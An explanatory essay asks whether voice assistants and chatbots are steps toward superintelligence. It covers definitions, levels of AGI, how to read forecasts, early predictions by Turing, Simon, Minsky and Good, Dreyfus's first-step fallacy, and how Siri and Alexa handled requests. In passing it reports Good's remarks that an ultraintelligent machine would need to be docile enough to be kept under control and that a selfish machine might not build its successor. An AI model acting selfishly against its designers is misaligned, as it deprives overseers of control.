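# Are current AI systems a step toward superintelligence, and why are forecasts so uncertain?

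## What superintelligence means and what counts as a step toward it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all cognitive domains. Since 2011, people have asked whether everyday software such as Apple's voice assistant Siri, which can set reminders, leads toward superintelligence. They have asked the same about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT since 2022.

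"Siri is only the beginning," the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in 2015, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He predicted that within a decade, programs able to do particular human tasks would spread through shops, hospitals and offices. He added that this progress obscured how far machines remained from an ordinary person, who can drive, ski, talk about almost anything and plan for retirement. A reader can accept both claims and still not know whether Siri was a step toward superintelligence, because that depends on what "superintelligence" and "step" mean.

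### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks, however well. A chess program is narrow, and so is a voice assistant that turns spoken requests into a fixed set of supported actions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks and which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a much harder standard to meet.

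Discussions of superintelligence usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from dealing with other people to making original discoveries in science, and they also include wisdom. He left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

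*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Koch gives the example of a machine that works out general relativity, which took Einstein a decade, within an hour of first thinking about it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel pieces. As the EA Forum words Bostrom's condition, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. Today's corporations do not meet that condition. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

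Speed is the contested one. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) argued that adding parallel hardware can always make a program faster, so it is hard to connect speed as such with any advance in the program's intelligence. This is a fair objection to calling a computer intelligent because it is fast. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's case, which starts with a mind that already reasons as well as a person and then gives it a thousand years of thinking time.

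Definitions also differ in how capable a system must be. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine much smarter than any living individual would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition but could still perform worse than an entire research field. The DeepMind group does not try to set an exact threshold, because it treats intelligence as a continuum. Its model is the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On such a scale, AGI and superintelligence are regions with a wide gap between them. The group uses the score to guide its thinking and does not measure real systems with it.

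The word "superintelligence" has come to be used even more loosely outside research. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects to executives who apply the name to AI in general.

### Performance and generality

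Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two quantities, performance and generality. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), separates them. Performance (depth) is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The grid below combines the two and shows some of the systems that the DeepMind researchers placed in it.

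| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
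| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | superintelligence, not yet achieved |

Siri stands a row higher than ChatGPT because narrow and general systems are graded differently. Siri's grade covers only the few tasks it performs, while a general system's grade is the minimum level it reaches over most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but handled mathematics and factual accuracy at the Emerging level, so its overall grade was Emerging.

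The grid also shows why superhuman skill at one task is not superintelligence. Stockfish beats every human at chess, but getting even better at chess would not move it closer to the general column. Bundling a thousand such programs together would not be enough either. The general column requires the ability to learn new skills, since no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use, and the bundle would fail at any task nobody had written a module for.

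People sometimes describe AI as superintelligent in a single subject. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that AI systems were "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He also called their capabilities "spiky" and said they could still fall short in common sense. In the grid's terms, he was describing superhuman performance on some of the tasks in the general column. Genewein and colleagues similarly consider the models of 2026 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. The grid's Emerging grade applies to the ChatGPT of 2023 and does not automatically apply to later products with that name.

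Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions of AGI in the grid. Two researchers' view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI corresponds to level 1, several older academic definitions to level 2, and OpenAI's threshold of labour replacement to level 4. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because their definitions can be three levels apart.

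The framework's creators concede some of its weak points. They offer no benchmark, call their own placements approximate, and decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the framework's two columns treat breadth as a yes-or-no property. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that there is no set procedure for revising the levels and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to DeepMind, which has its own systems to grade.

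According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, along with Siri and Alexa. This fits poorly with a definition of narrow AI as handling one task or a small fixed set, since ChatGPT drafts essays, writes code and solves equations. The classification makes more sense if it is about adapting to novel goals, which the paper treats as the human ability that narrow systems lack. A graded scale is better suited to measuring progress than a label. The paper reports results on one built from ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with high marks for reading and mathematics and low ones for long-term memory storage.

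### Four senses of "a step toward"

How much one AI system derives from another depends on how engineers make them. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, as a procedure gradually adjusts numbers inside the program to improve its outputs. A neural network is such a program made of many simple connected units, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, set the strength of the connections. A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system.

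With that vocabulary, "a step toward" can mean at least four different things.

A later system may be a larger version of an earlier one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) had nearly the same design as GPT-2 (2019), with far more weights and more training text. If enlarging current designs in this way were enough to reach superintelligence, the remaining progress would require only chips, data and money. Whether it is enough is disputed. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a companion page to a book that warns against building superintelligence, considers both possibilities. A little more scale might be enough, as human brains broadly resemble chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. Or current designs may lack some component of general intelligence, and supplying it may take anywhere from one to four new inventions.

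The later system may instead reuse one part of the earlier one. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, depends on attention, a technique that lets a network weigh how relevant each piece of its input is to every other piece. Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, but enlarging a translation program would not have produced AlphaFold.

An earlier product sometimes contributes money, data or hardware to a later one, rather than technical ideas. Spending on video games, for example, funded the development of fast graphics chips. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two of these chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that turned much of the field toward neural networks. An AI system can also contribute labour, by helping to design its successor. The mathematician Irving John Good based his 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion" on that possibility.

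Lastly, a success can be evidence about what is feasible, but how much evidence depends on how the system succeeded. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it searched through enormous numbers of positions and judged them with rules that its engineers had tuned for chess. The match showed that a machine could win at chess but gave little evidence about whether machines could do legal work or cook. The programs that later taught themselves to play Atari video games were much less impressive intellectually, but they were better evidence of generality because the same learning procedure worked for many games. However a system succeeds, people should change their estimates only to the extent that they had thought it might fail.

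A system can be a step toward superintelligence in one of these senses and not in another. A reminder program might contribute revenue and recordings of speech, even though a larger version of it would get no closer to superintelligence. In that case, "yes" and "no" are both correct answers to the stranger's question. It is a mistake to infer one sense from another, for example to conclude that a bigger assistant would outthink its owner because assistants drew investment into AI.

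### How to read a forecast

Careful forecasters predict when superintelligence might arrive by giving a probability distribution, not a single year. The distribution divides 100% probability among the possible years and "never". The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks superintelligence is 50% likely to have arrived. An 80% interval runs from the year by which that probability reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%. The median a survey reports for a group is usually the middle answer among the respondents, which doesn't show how far apart their answers are.

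Suppose that three people, at the end of 2026, give these odds that superintelligence will exist. The numbers are invented.

| By the end of | Ada | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 15% | 12% | 1% |
| 2033 | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 2043 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 92% | 70% | 97% |

Ada's median is 2033 and Ben's is 2043, but their odds for the next three years differ by only three percentage points. They might both think it somewhat possible that present methods are nearly sufficient, but disagree about how long it will take if they aren't. Ada would then expect a few more years and Ben a few more decades. Carla has the same median as Ben, but her odds for 2029 are a twelfth of his because she feels sure that a long programme of research still lies ahead. Her 80% interval runs from about 2034 to the mid-2050s, while Ben's runs from 2029 to some time after 2060. For anyone deciding what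 to do before 2030, the relevant choice is between Carla's forecast and the other two, but grouping the forecasts by median would put Ben with Carla.

Genewein and colleagues expect median forecasts to mislead for a related reason. If progress compounds, a small error in the assumed growth rate becomes a large error in the predicted date, so the median "may not be very informative for decision-making".

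A forecast's numbers apply to a particular milestone and usually depend on some conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects the milestones in use, including the "high-level machine intelligence" of expert surveys, which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a weaker requirement than superintelligence, so it should be met no later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in November 2026 that people also use "timelines" for the wait until AI has some effect in the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts he was discussing, distinguishes AI that could take over AI research from AI that could do all white-collar work, and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies stopped development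 next year, a late arrival would not prove such a forecast wrong.

Even when people agree on a milestone, they may not be able to say when it was reached. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and that two people would probably not agree even on the year. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It* observes that there was no exact day when chess programs began to play at human level, though they had passed that level by the time one could crush the world champion.

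## 1950 to 2010: early predictions of machine intelligence and how they fared

Researchers began to put dates on machine intelligence in 1950, and enough time has passed to check most of the early forecasts. The best known came from the mathematicians Alan Turing and Irving John Good in Britain, and from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky in the United States. All four predicted faster progress than occurred. Some of their forecasts were wrong only about the date, but in others they also misjudged what a success such as winning at chess would mean for intelligence in general.

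### Turing, Simon and Minsky

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would choose correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes. This is a weaker milestone than AGI, since a program could reach it and still be unable to do most jobs.

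Turing's confidence came from a mathematical argument. A digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states, so he saw no need for a new kind of hardware. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, Turing reckoned that writing the program by hand might take sixty people fifty years, and he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.

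No program in 2000 could play the game that well. An online guide to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes the prediction as "approximately borne out" by modern language models. If so, Turing was right that machines could do it, but his date was at least two decades too early. He was also right to look for an alternative to hand-written rules, because language models learn from examples.

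Simon made his first famous forecasts on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Simon had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* notes that the strongest chess programs still played well below master level in 1968. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997.

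The chess forecast was based on a program that Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess player who had read about the program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". He was right that it would not come true within ten years. The forecast's other fault was to treat chess as central to intelligence, since Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites a history of the field to show that its founders believed anyone who understood great chess would have found the core of human intellect.

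Simon's other famous forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate this forecast. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough surroundings, some unstructured problem-solving and face-to-face service. This qualifies his economic forecast but hardly changes his technical one, since people could stay employed even if machines were able to do every job. The technical forecast was wrong, because machines still could not do all human work by 1980.

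Minsky may never have made the most extravagant forecast attributed to him. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Other researchers told Darrach to allow fifteen years. Darrach's main example was Shakey, a wheeled robot in California that understood about 100 words of English and could push a ramp against a platform, drive up it and knock a block off. He also mentioned a program that beat all but a few of the world's best checkers players and another that outplayed some gifted amateurs at chess.

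No such machine existed by 1978 or 1985. But Minsky denied the quotation, and Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later said he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could find no record of him endorsing that range before 1981.

It is fairer to judge Minsky by what he published. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess that year, but no computer was close to general intelligence. Minsky got the date wrong, though nothing that had happened by then showed that artificial intelligence was impossible.

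The field as a whole was more cautious than its most quotable members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Computers had not reached that level by 1992 or by 2022, when ChatGPT was new and still far from an adult's range of abilities, so the first two groups were wrong and the third may yet prove right.

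### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

According to Wilks, Turing warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave an argument for what would happen next.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
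2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

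Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 nearly follows from them. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it would be their best design. Since it would also be much better than people at designing machines, it should be able to improve on that design, unless it was already close to the limit of what anyone could build.

The first three steps don't involve speed, so step 4 is the one that needs evidence. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a better one, the next takes six months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into two years. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the second might take eighteen months and the third more than two years. Every machine would still design a better one, as step 3 requires, but there would be no explosion. The outcome depends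 on whether added intelligence speeds up research more than growing difficulty slows it down. Later researchers have written this condition as an equation, but nobody could measure either quantity in 1965. A designer may also have to wait for experiments and new chips, however fast it thinks. Good had also noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not design its successor.

The argument also doesn't give a date for the first such machine, but Good offered dates separately, and Muehlhauser collected them. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, and by 1970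 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994.

Good was better at guessing the method. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and would have to do many things in parallel. Neural networks on parallel chips now dominate the field, though nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine with them.

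In 1962, he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for only a little more.

### The first-step fallacy

Good assumed that the later stages would need more of what had worked in the earlier ones. In the same years, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was attacking that assumption across the field. His RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), traced AI researchers' optimism to early successes with simple programs and a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief is true, a program that solves small puzzles needs only to grow, but otherwise it may lack something that the larger problem requires.

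Dreyfus thought the programs of his day lacked three human abilities. People stay vaguely aware of things they are not attending to, as a chess player studying one part of the board stays aware of the rest. They can tell what is essential in a situation from what is incidental, and they can follow a sentence or a scene without first resolving every ambiguity. He thought programmers could expect to succeed at tasks that needed none of these abilities, but concluded that progress on other tasks would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

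Dreyfus called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition of it as the claim that since the first work on computer intelligence "we have been inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that every improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

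AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or mocked him. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) wrote that the best of the difficulties Dreyfus raised was the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report expecting to side with the critics, but came to think that Dreyfus had been "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons" about the methods of the 1960s. He does fault Dreyfus for careless wording, because Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant one running the kind of program then in use.

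Expert systems in the 1980s were a good example of the fallacy. Companies built these programs from rules that engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. One, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But expert systems failed in situations that their rules did not cover. Mitchell argues that the specialists relied on common sense that they were not aware of and so never put into the rules. Adding more rules did not fix this, and by the end of the decade funding had collapsed in what researchers call an "AI winter".

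Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived Dreyfus's objection for the era of neural networks. The first of the four fallacies in her paper is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She found that people had described Deep Blue, then IBM's question-answering system Watson, then OpenAI's GPT-3 as a step or a first step toward something general.

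Her other fallacies help explain why the mistake is so easy to make. People judge a task by how hard it is for them. Chess takes years of study and crossing a crowded pavement takes little thought, so a chess program looks much closer to a mind than it is. Researchers also name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, which leads journalists to report that computers read better than humans.

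### When the objection holds

The first-step fallacy is to infer that a method that solves a simple version of a problem will also solve the full version. Success on the simple version doesn't prove this, but it doesn't show that the method will fail either. The monkey comparison is persuasive because everybody knows that trees end far short of the moon, but nobody knows in advance how far an AI method can go.

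Dreyfus's objection is strongest when the simple version of a problem leaves out whatever makes the full one hard. Shakey, for example, moved among plain blocks and ramps, without the clutter and ambiguity of an ordinary street. The objection is also strong when the number of possibilities multiplies. If a program has to consider ten options at every step, a three-step plan has a thousand variants and a twenty-step plan has a hundred billion billion. Fortune magazine reported in 1982, in an article that used the phrase "first-step fallacy", that researchers usually ran into this problem when they tried to take the next step.

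Neural networks are the best case against the view that early successes in AI lead nowhere. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early network, the perceptron, to be the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. The networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on fairly simple examples but, in Mitchell's account, could not scale up to complex ones. A sceptic in 1990 could have called them a dead end. Around 2010, much larger datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods made it possible to scale up the networks, and their descendants came to recognise speech, translate and predict how proteins fold. The early successes were steps toward systems that could do those tasks.

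Whether Dreyfus was right depends on what he meant. If he meant the hardware, he was wrong, because modern neural networks run on digital computers. If he meant hand-written rules, as Muehlhauser reads him, then the field had to change its methods before it could advance. In 2021, Mitchell considered it an open question whether more layers and more data could produce real understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing".

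A single demonstration can't show whether a method leads toward general intelligence, but a series of results can help. Researchers can make the problem harder in stages and measure how much more computation each stage needs. If each stage needs a thousand times more, the method is near its limit. If steady increases in resources keep producing steady improvement, the objection that the method is only a first step becomes weaker. Researchers can also give the system tasks that its developers did not prepare it for, and measure how much human work each one requires. Expert systems, for example, needed new interviews and new rules for every subject. Changing the wording or setting of a task the system already handles is another useful test, because a program that learned a shortcut will start to fail. Good results on all of these tests would make the "first step" objection much weaker, but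 they would not prove that the method can reach general intelligence, because a trend can stop just beyond the last measurement.

### What the failed forecasts are evidence of

The record of AI forecasts is patchier than the claim that researchers always predict success in twenty years and are always wrong would suggest. Muehlhauser found that the most optimistic period ran from 1956 to about 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. One collection of forecasts contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, all made by extrapolating computer power to an estimate of the brain's.

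That collection of 65 forecasts is also an odd sample. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, assembled the original version. Five of the forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. If the forecasts cluster around a certain number of years ahead, or if the experts' forecasts resemble the amateurs', the reason may be that the forecasters were talking to one another. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

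Selective quotation also biases the record of early predictions. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, but people remember the ones that did. Mitchell lists Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, among the optimists because in 1961 he expected something like a science-fiction robot to come out of the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. But Muehlhauser cites him as a sceptic because, in a panel discussion that year, Shannon suggested that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed then.

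Even with a perfect sample, a missed date would be better evidence about the forecaster than about the event. Suppose someone in 1960 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 1980, 30% for the eighty years after that, and 20% for later still or never. When 1980 passes without it, the first possibility is ruled out and the other two figures scale up to 60% and 40%. The chance of "later or never" has doubled, although nobody has found a reason to think human-level AI is impossible. The miss should also reduce trust in the forecaster's method, which in the 1960s usually meant extrapolating from a few demonstrations. It is weaker evidence against forecasts made by other methods, though those may have their own flaws.

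Some later forecasts from this period are only now reaching their predicted dates. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind did not yet count the models of 2026 as AGI. By that standard Legg was also too early, but perhaps by only a few years, whereas Good's date of 1978 is already off by almost half a century.

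## 2010 to 2026: voice assistants and whether they led toward superintelligence

Apple put Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and Amazon released Alexa three years later. People could now ask a machine for something in ordinary speech and often get it, so these products seemed much closer to the computers of science fiction than a chess program did. But their software sorted each request into one of a limited number of actions engineers had prepared. Between 2014 and 2017, scientists and philosophers disagreed about whether such products were any guide to superintelligence. Amazon and Apple have since rebuilt both assistants on large language models.

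### From a military research project to the iPhone

Siri came out of SRI International, a research institute in California, and a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, SRI received $22 million in 2003 to develop a personal assistant that could learn. It named the project CALO, which SRI's *Artificial intelligence* spells out as Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. The wider DARPA programme ran for five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions.

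These researchers wanted CALO to reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and respond robustly to surprise. HuffPost describes the intended result as a helper on a personal computer that would learn by observing its user's behaviour and the people, projects and topics in her work.

SRI spun off a company, Siri, Inc., in 2007 to bring the technology to consumers. The company raised $24 million, according to SRI's *Siri*, and Apple bought it in April 2010. The product that reached the phone was useful, but its aim was far smaller than CALO's. Speech research as a whole had also narrowed. Mariani, Rosset and colleagues (2014) recall in *Natural Interaction with Robots, Knowbots and Smartphones* that conversation between people and machines proved much harder than researchers had first expected, so interest shifted to easier tasks such as voice commands and dictation.

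### How an assistant handled a request

Suppose that someone tells an early assistant, "Remind me to call my mother at five." The software goes through four stages.

1. Speech to text. The phone sends a recording to remote servers, where a speech recogniser turns it into words. The recogniser weighs how well the sounds match each word against how likely the words are to occur together, so it prefers "call my mother" to a string of nonsense that sounds similar.
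2. Classifying the request. A second program compares the text with the actions that the assistant supports. Engineers call each such action an intent. Here the best match is "create a reminder". USPTO.report, which republishes an Apple patent that goes back to a 2011 application, includes a version in which the chosen intent must also pass a confidence threshold.
3. Filling in the details. Each intent has blanks, called slots, for the facts it needs. The program puts "call my mother" in the slot for the task and 5 p.m. in the slot for the time. If it finds no time, it can ask for one.
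4. Calling a service. The assistant passes the completed form to the reminders app, which saves an alert for five o'clock. A speech synthesiser then reads out a confirmation.

The assistant can set a reminder to "call my mother" without any information about what a mother is or why anyone would call one, because the reminders app only has to display that text at the right time.

Siri's designers organised the supported actions by subject. Didier Guzzoni, Charles Baur and Adam Cheyer described the approach in a paper, *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies*. An ontology here is a structured description of a subject. One for restaurants might record that a booking has a place, a date and a number of guests. An active ontology is also a program that can process requests about its subject. Apple now holds a patent, *Method and apparatus for building an intelligent automated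 assistant*, in which outside services register with an active ontology so that the assistant can use them. Tom Gruber, a co-founder of Siri, Inc., writes in *Intelligent UI*, on his website, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google "largely followed the same approach".

Amazon's Alexa gets its abilities from packages called skills, many of them made by outside developers. *Just ASK*, a paper from Amazon (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), gives the example of a skill that reads horoscopes. The developer names an intent, "GetHoroscope", gives it one slot for a star sign and another for a date, and supplies sample sentences such as "what is the horoscope for" followed by a sign. The developer also writes the web program that produces the horoscope.

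Amazon's software then built two recognisers from those samples. One followed fixed rules and always recognised the sentences that the developer had listed. The other was a statistical model that learned from the samples to recognise sentences that nobody had listed. Alexa therefore combined hand-written rules with machine learning, and Amazon used neural networks for some of this work. But the learned part could only choose among actions that people had already defined.

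AppleInsider's *Apple's smart to-do list uses context to create and trigger tasks* reported on an Apple patent filing that included a slightly different request, "Remind me to call my mom next time I am on the phone", which the iPhone could not handle at the time.

| Stage | "Remind me to call my mother at five" | "Remind me to call my mom next time I am on the phone" |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | every word correct | every word correct |
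| Classify the request | create a reminder | create a reminder |
| Fill in the details | task: call my mother; time: 5 p.m. | task: call my mom; time: none given |
| Call the service | saves an alert for 5 p.m. | no valid alert to save |

The second request fails even though the first two stages work. The phone could trigger a reminder at a time or a place, but it had no trigger for being on a call. An engineer could add one, but would then have to do separate work for another request in the same filing, "Remind me an hour before the surf is up", which depends on a wave forecast. A request such as "work out why my mother is annoyed with me" doesn't match any intent, so an assistant of this kind could only search the web, ask the user to rephrase or give up. A human secretary would know how to begin on all three requests without having heard any of them before.

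A limited set of actions can satisfy most users most of the time. Graus, Bennett and colleagues (2016) analysed six months of reminders that people had set with Microsoft's assistant Cortana and found that the most common type was tied to a time. This helps explain how an assistant could seem capable in daily use while unable to handle anything its makers had not planned for.

### Why adding skills did not produce general ability

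Each skill adds an ability to a voice assistant, and Amazon came close to testing whether enough of them would add up to general intelligence. Its own teams wanted new voice features faster than its language specialists could build them, so it created tools that let any developer add a skill. By November 2017 there were more than 25,000 skills, and developers were adding hundreds every week.

The skills remained separate programs. *SkillVet* (2021), an analysis of Alexa skills in 11 national markets, explains that a user opened a skill with a phrase such as "Alexa, open My Chef" and could then call its functions with particular phrases. Alexa's built-in abilities were unavailable until the skill closed. Amazon isolated skills so that a badly made one could not spoil the rest of the product, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this made conversation less natural.

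Because of this isolation, Alexa could not handle a request that needed two skills. Someone might say, "If it's going to rain on Saturday, move the picnic to Sunday and tell everyone." Separate skills might handle the weather, the calendar and the messages, but some program has to use the forecast to decide whether to change the calendar, and then write messages that reflect the change. Developers could not have written a connection for every combination, since 25,000 skills make more than 300 million pairs. Amazon built a feature that suggested one suitable skill when Alexa could not serve a request itself, but it did not combine several.

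In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Michael Loukides and Ben Lorica argued that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence," because generality depends on how abilities work together, not on how many there are. They gave the example of a self-driving car, which combines pattern recognition, planning and memory but cannot hold a conversation. Adding a chatbot that recommends restaurants and plays chess would not make the car any better at solving an unfamiliar problem.

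Their argument is sound about the pile itself, but it doesn't rule out a different program that learns to coordinate the pieces, which would make the pile a useful set of tools.

Each new task took less human work with Alexa than with the expert systems of the 1980s. Amazon supplied ready-made slots for things like dates, along with language models that shared data between skills, so a developer could start with a few sample sentences. The 25,000th skill took less work to make than the first, but Alexa still could not make new skills by itself. A person had to choose the intents and write the program behind them for each one.

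Kumar and colleagues at Amazon acknowledge the limits of their simple dialogue system and mention the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million university competition to advance spoken conversation. The entrants' chatbots reached customers as another Alexa skill.

### The dispute of 2014 to 2017

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the assistants into the debate about superintelligence. Their article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, lists Siri, Google Now and Cortana alongside self-driving cars and the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and calls them all "merely symptoms of an IT arms race" that rested on unprecedented investment and increasingly mature theory. The four scientists expected that such achievements would "probably pale against what the coming decades will bring".

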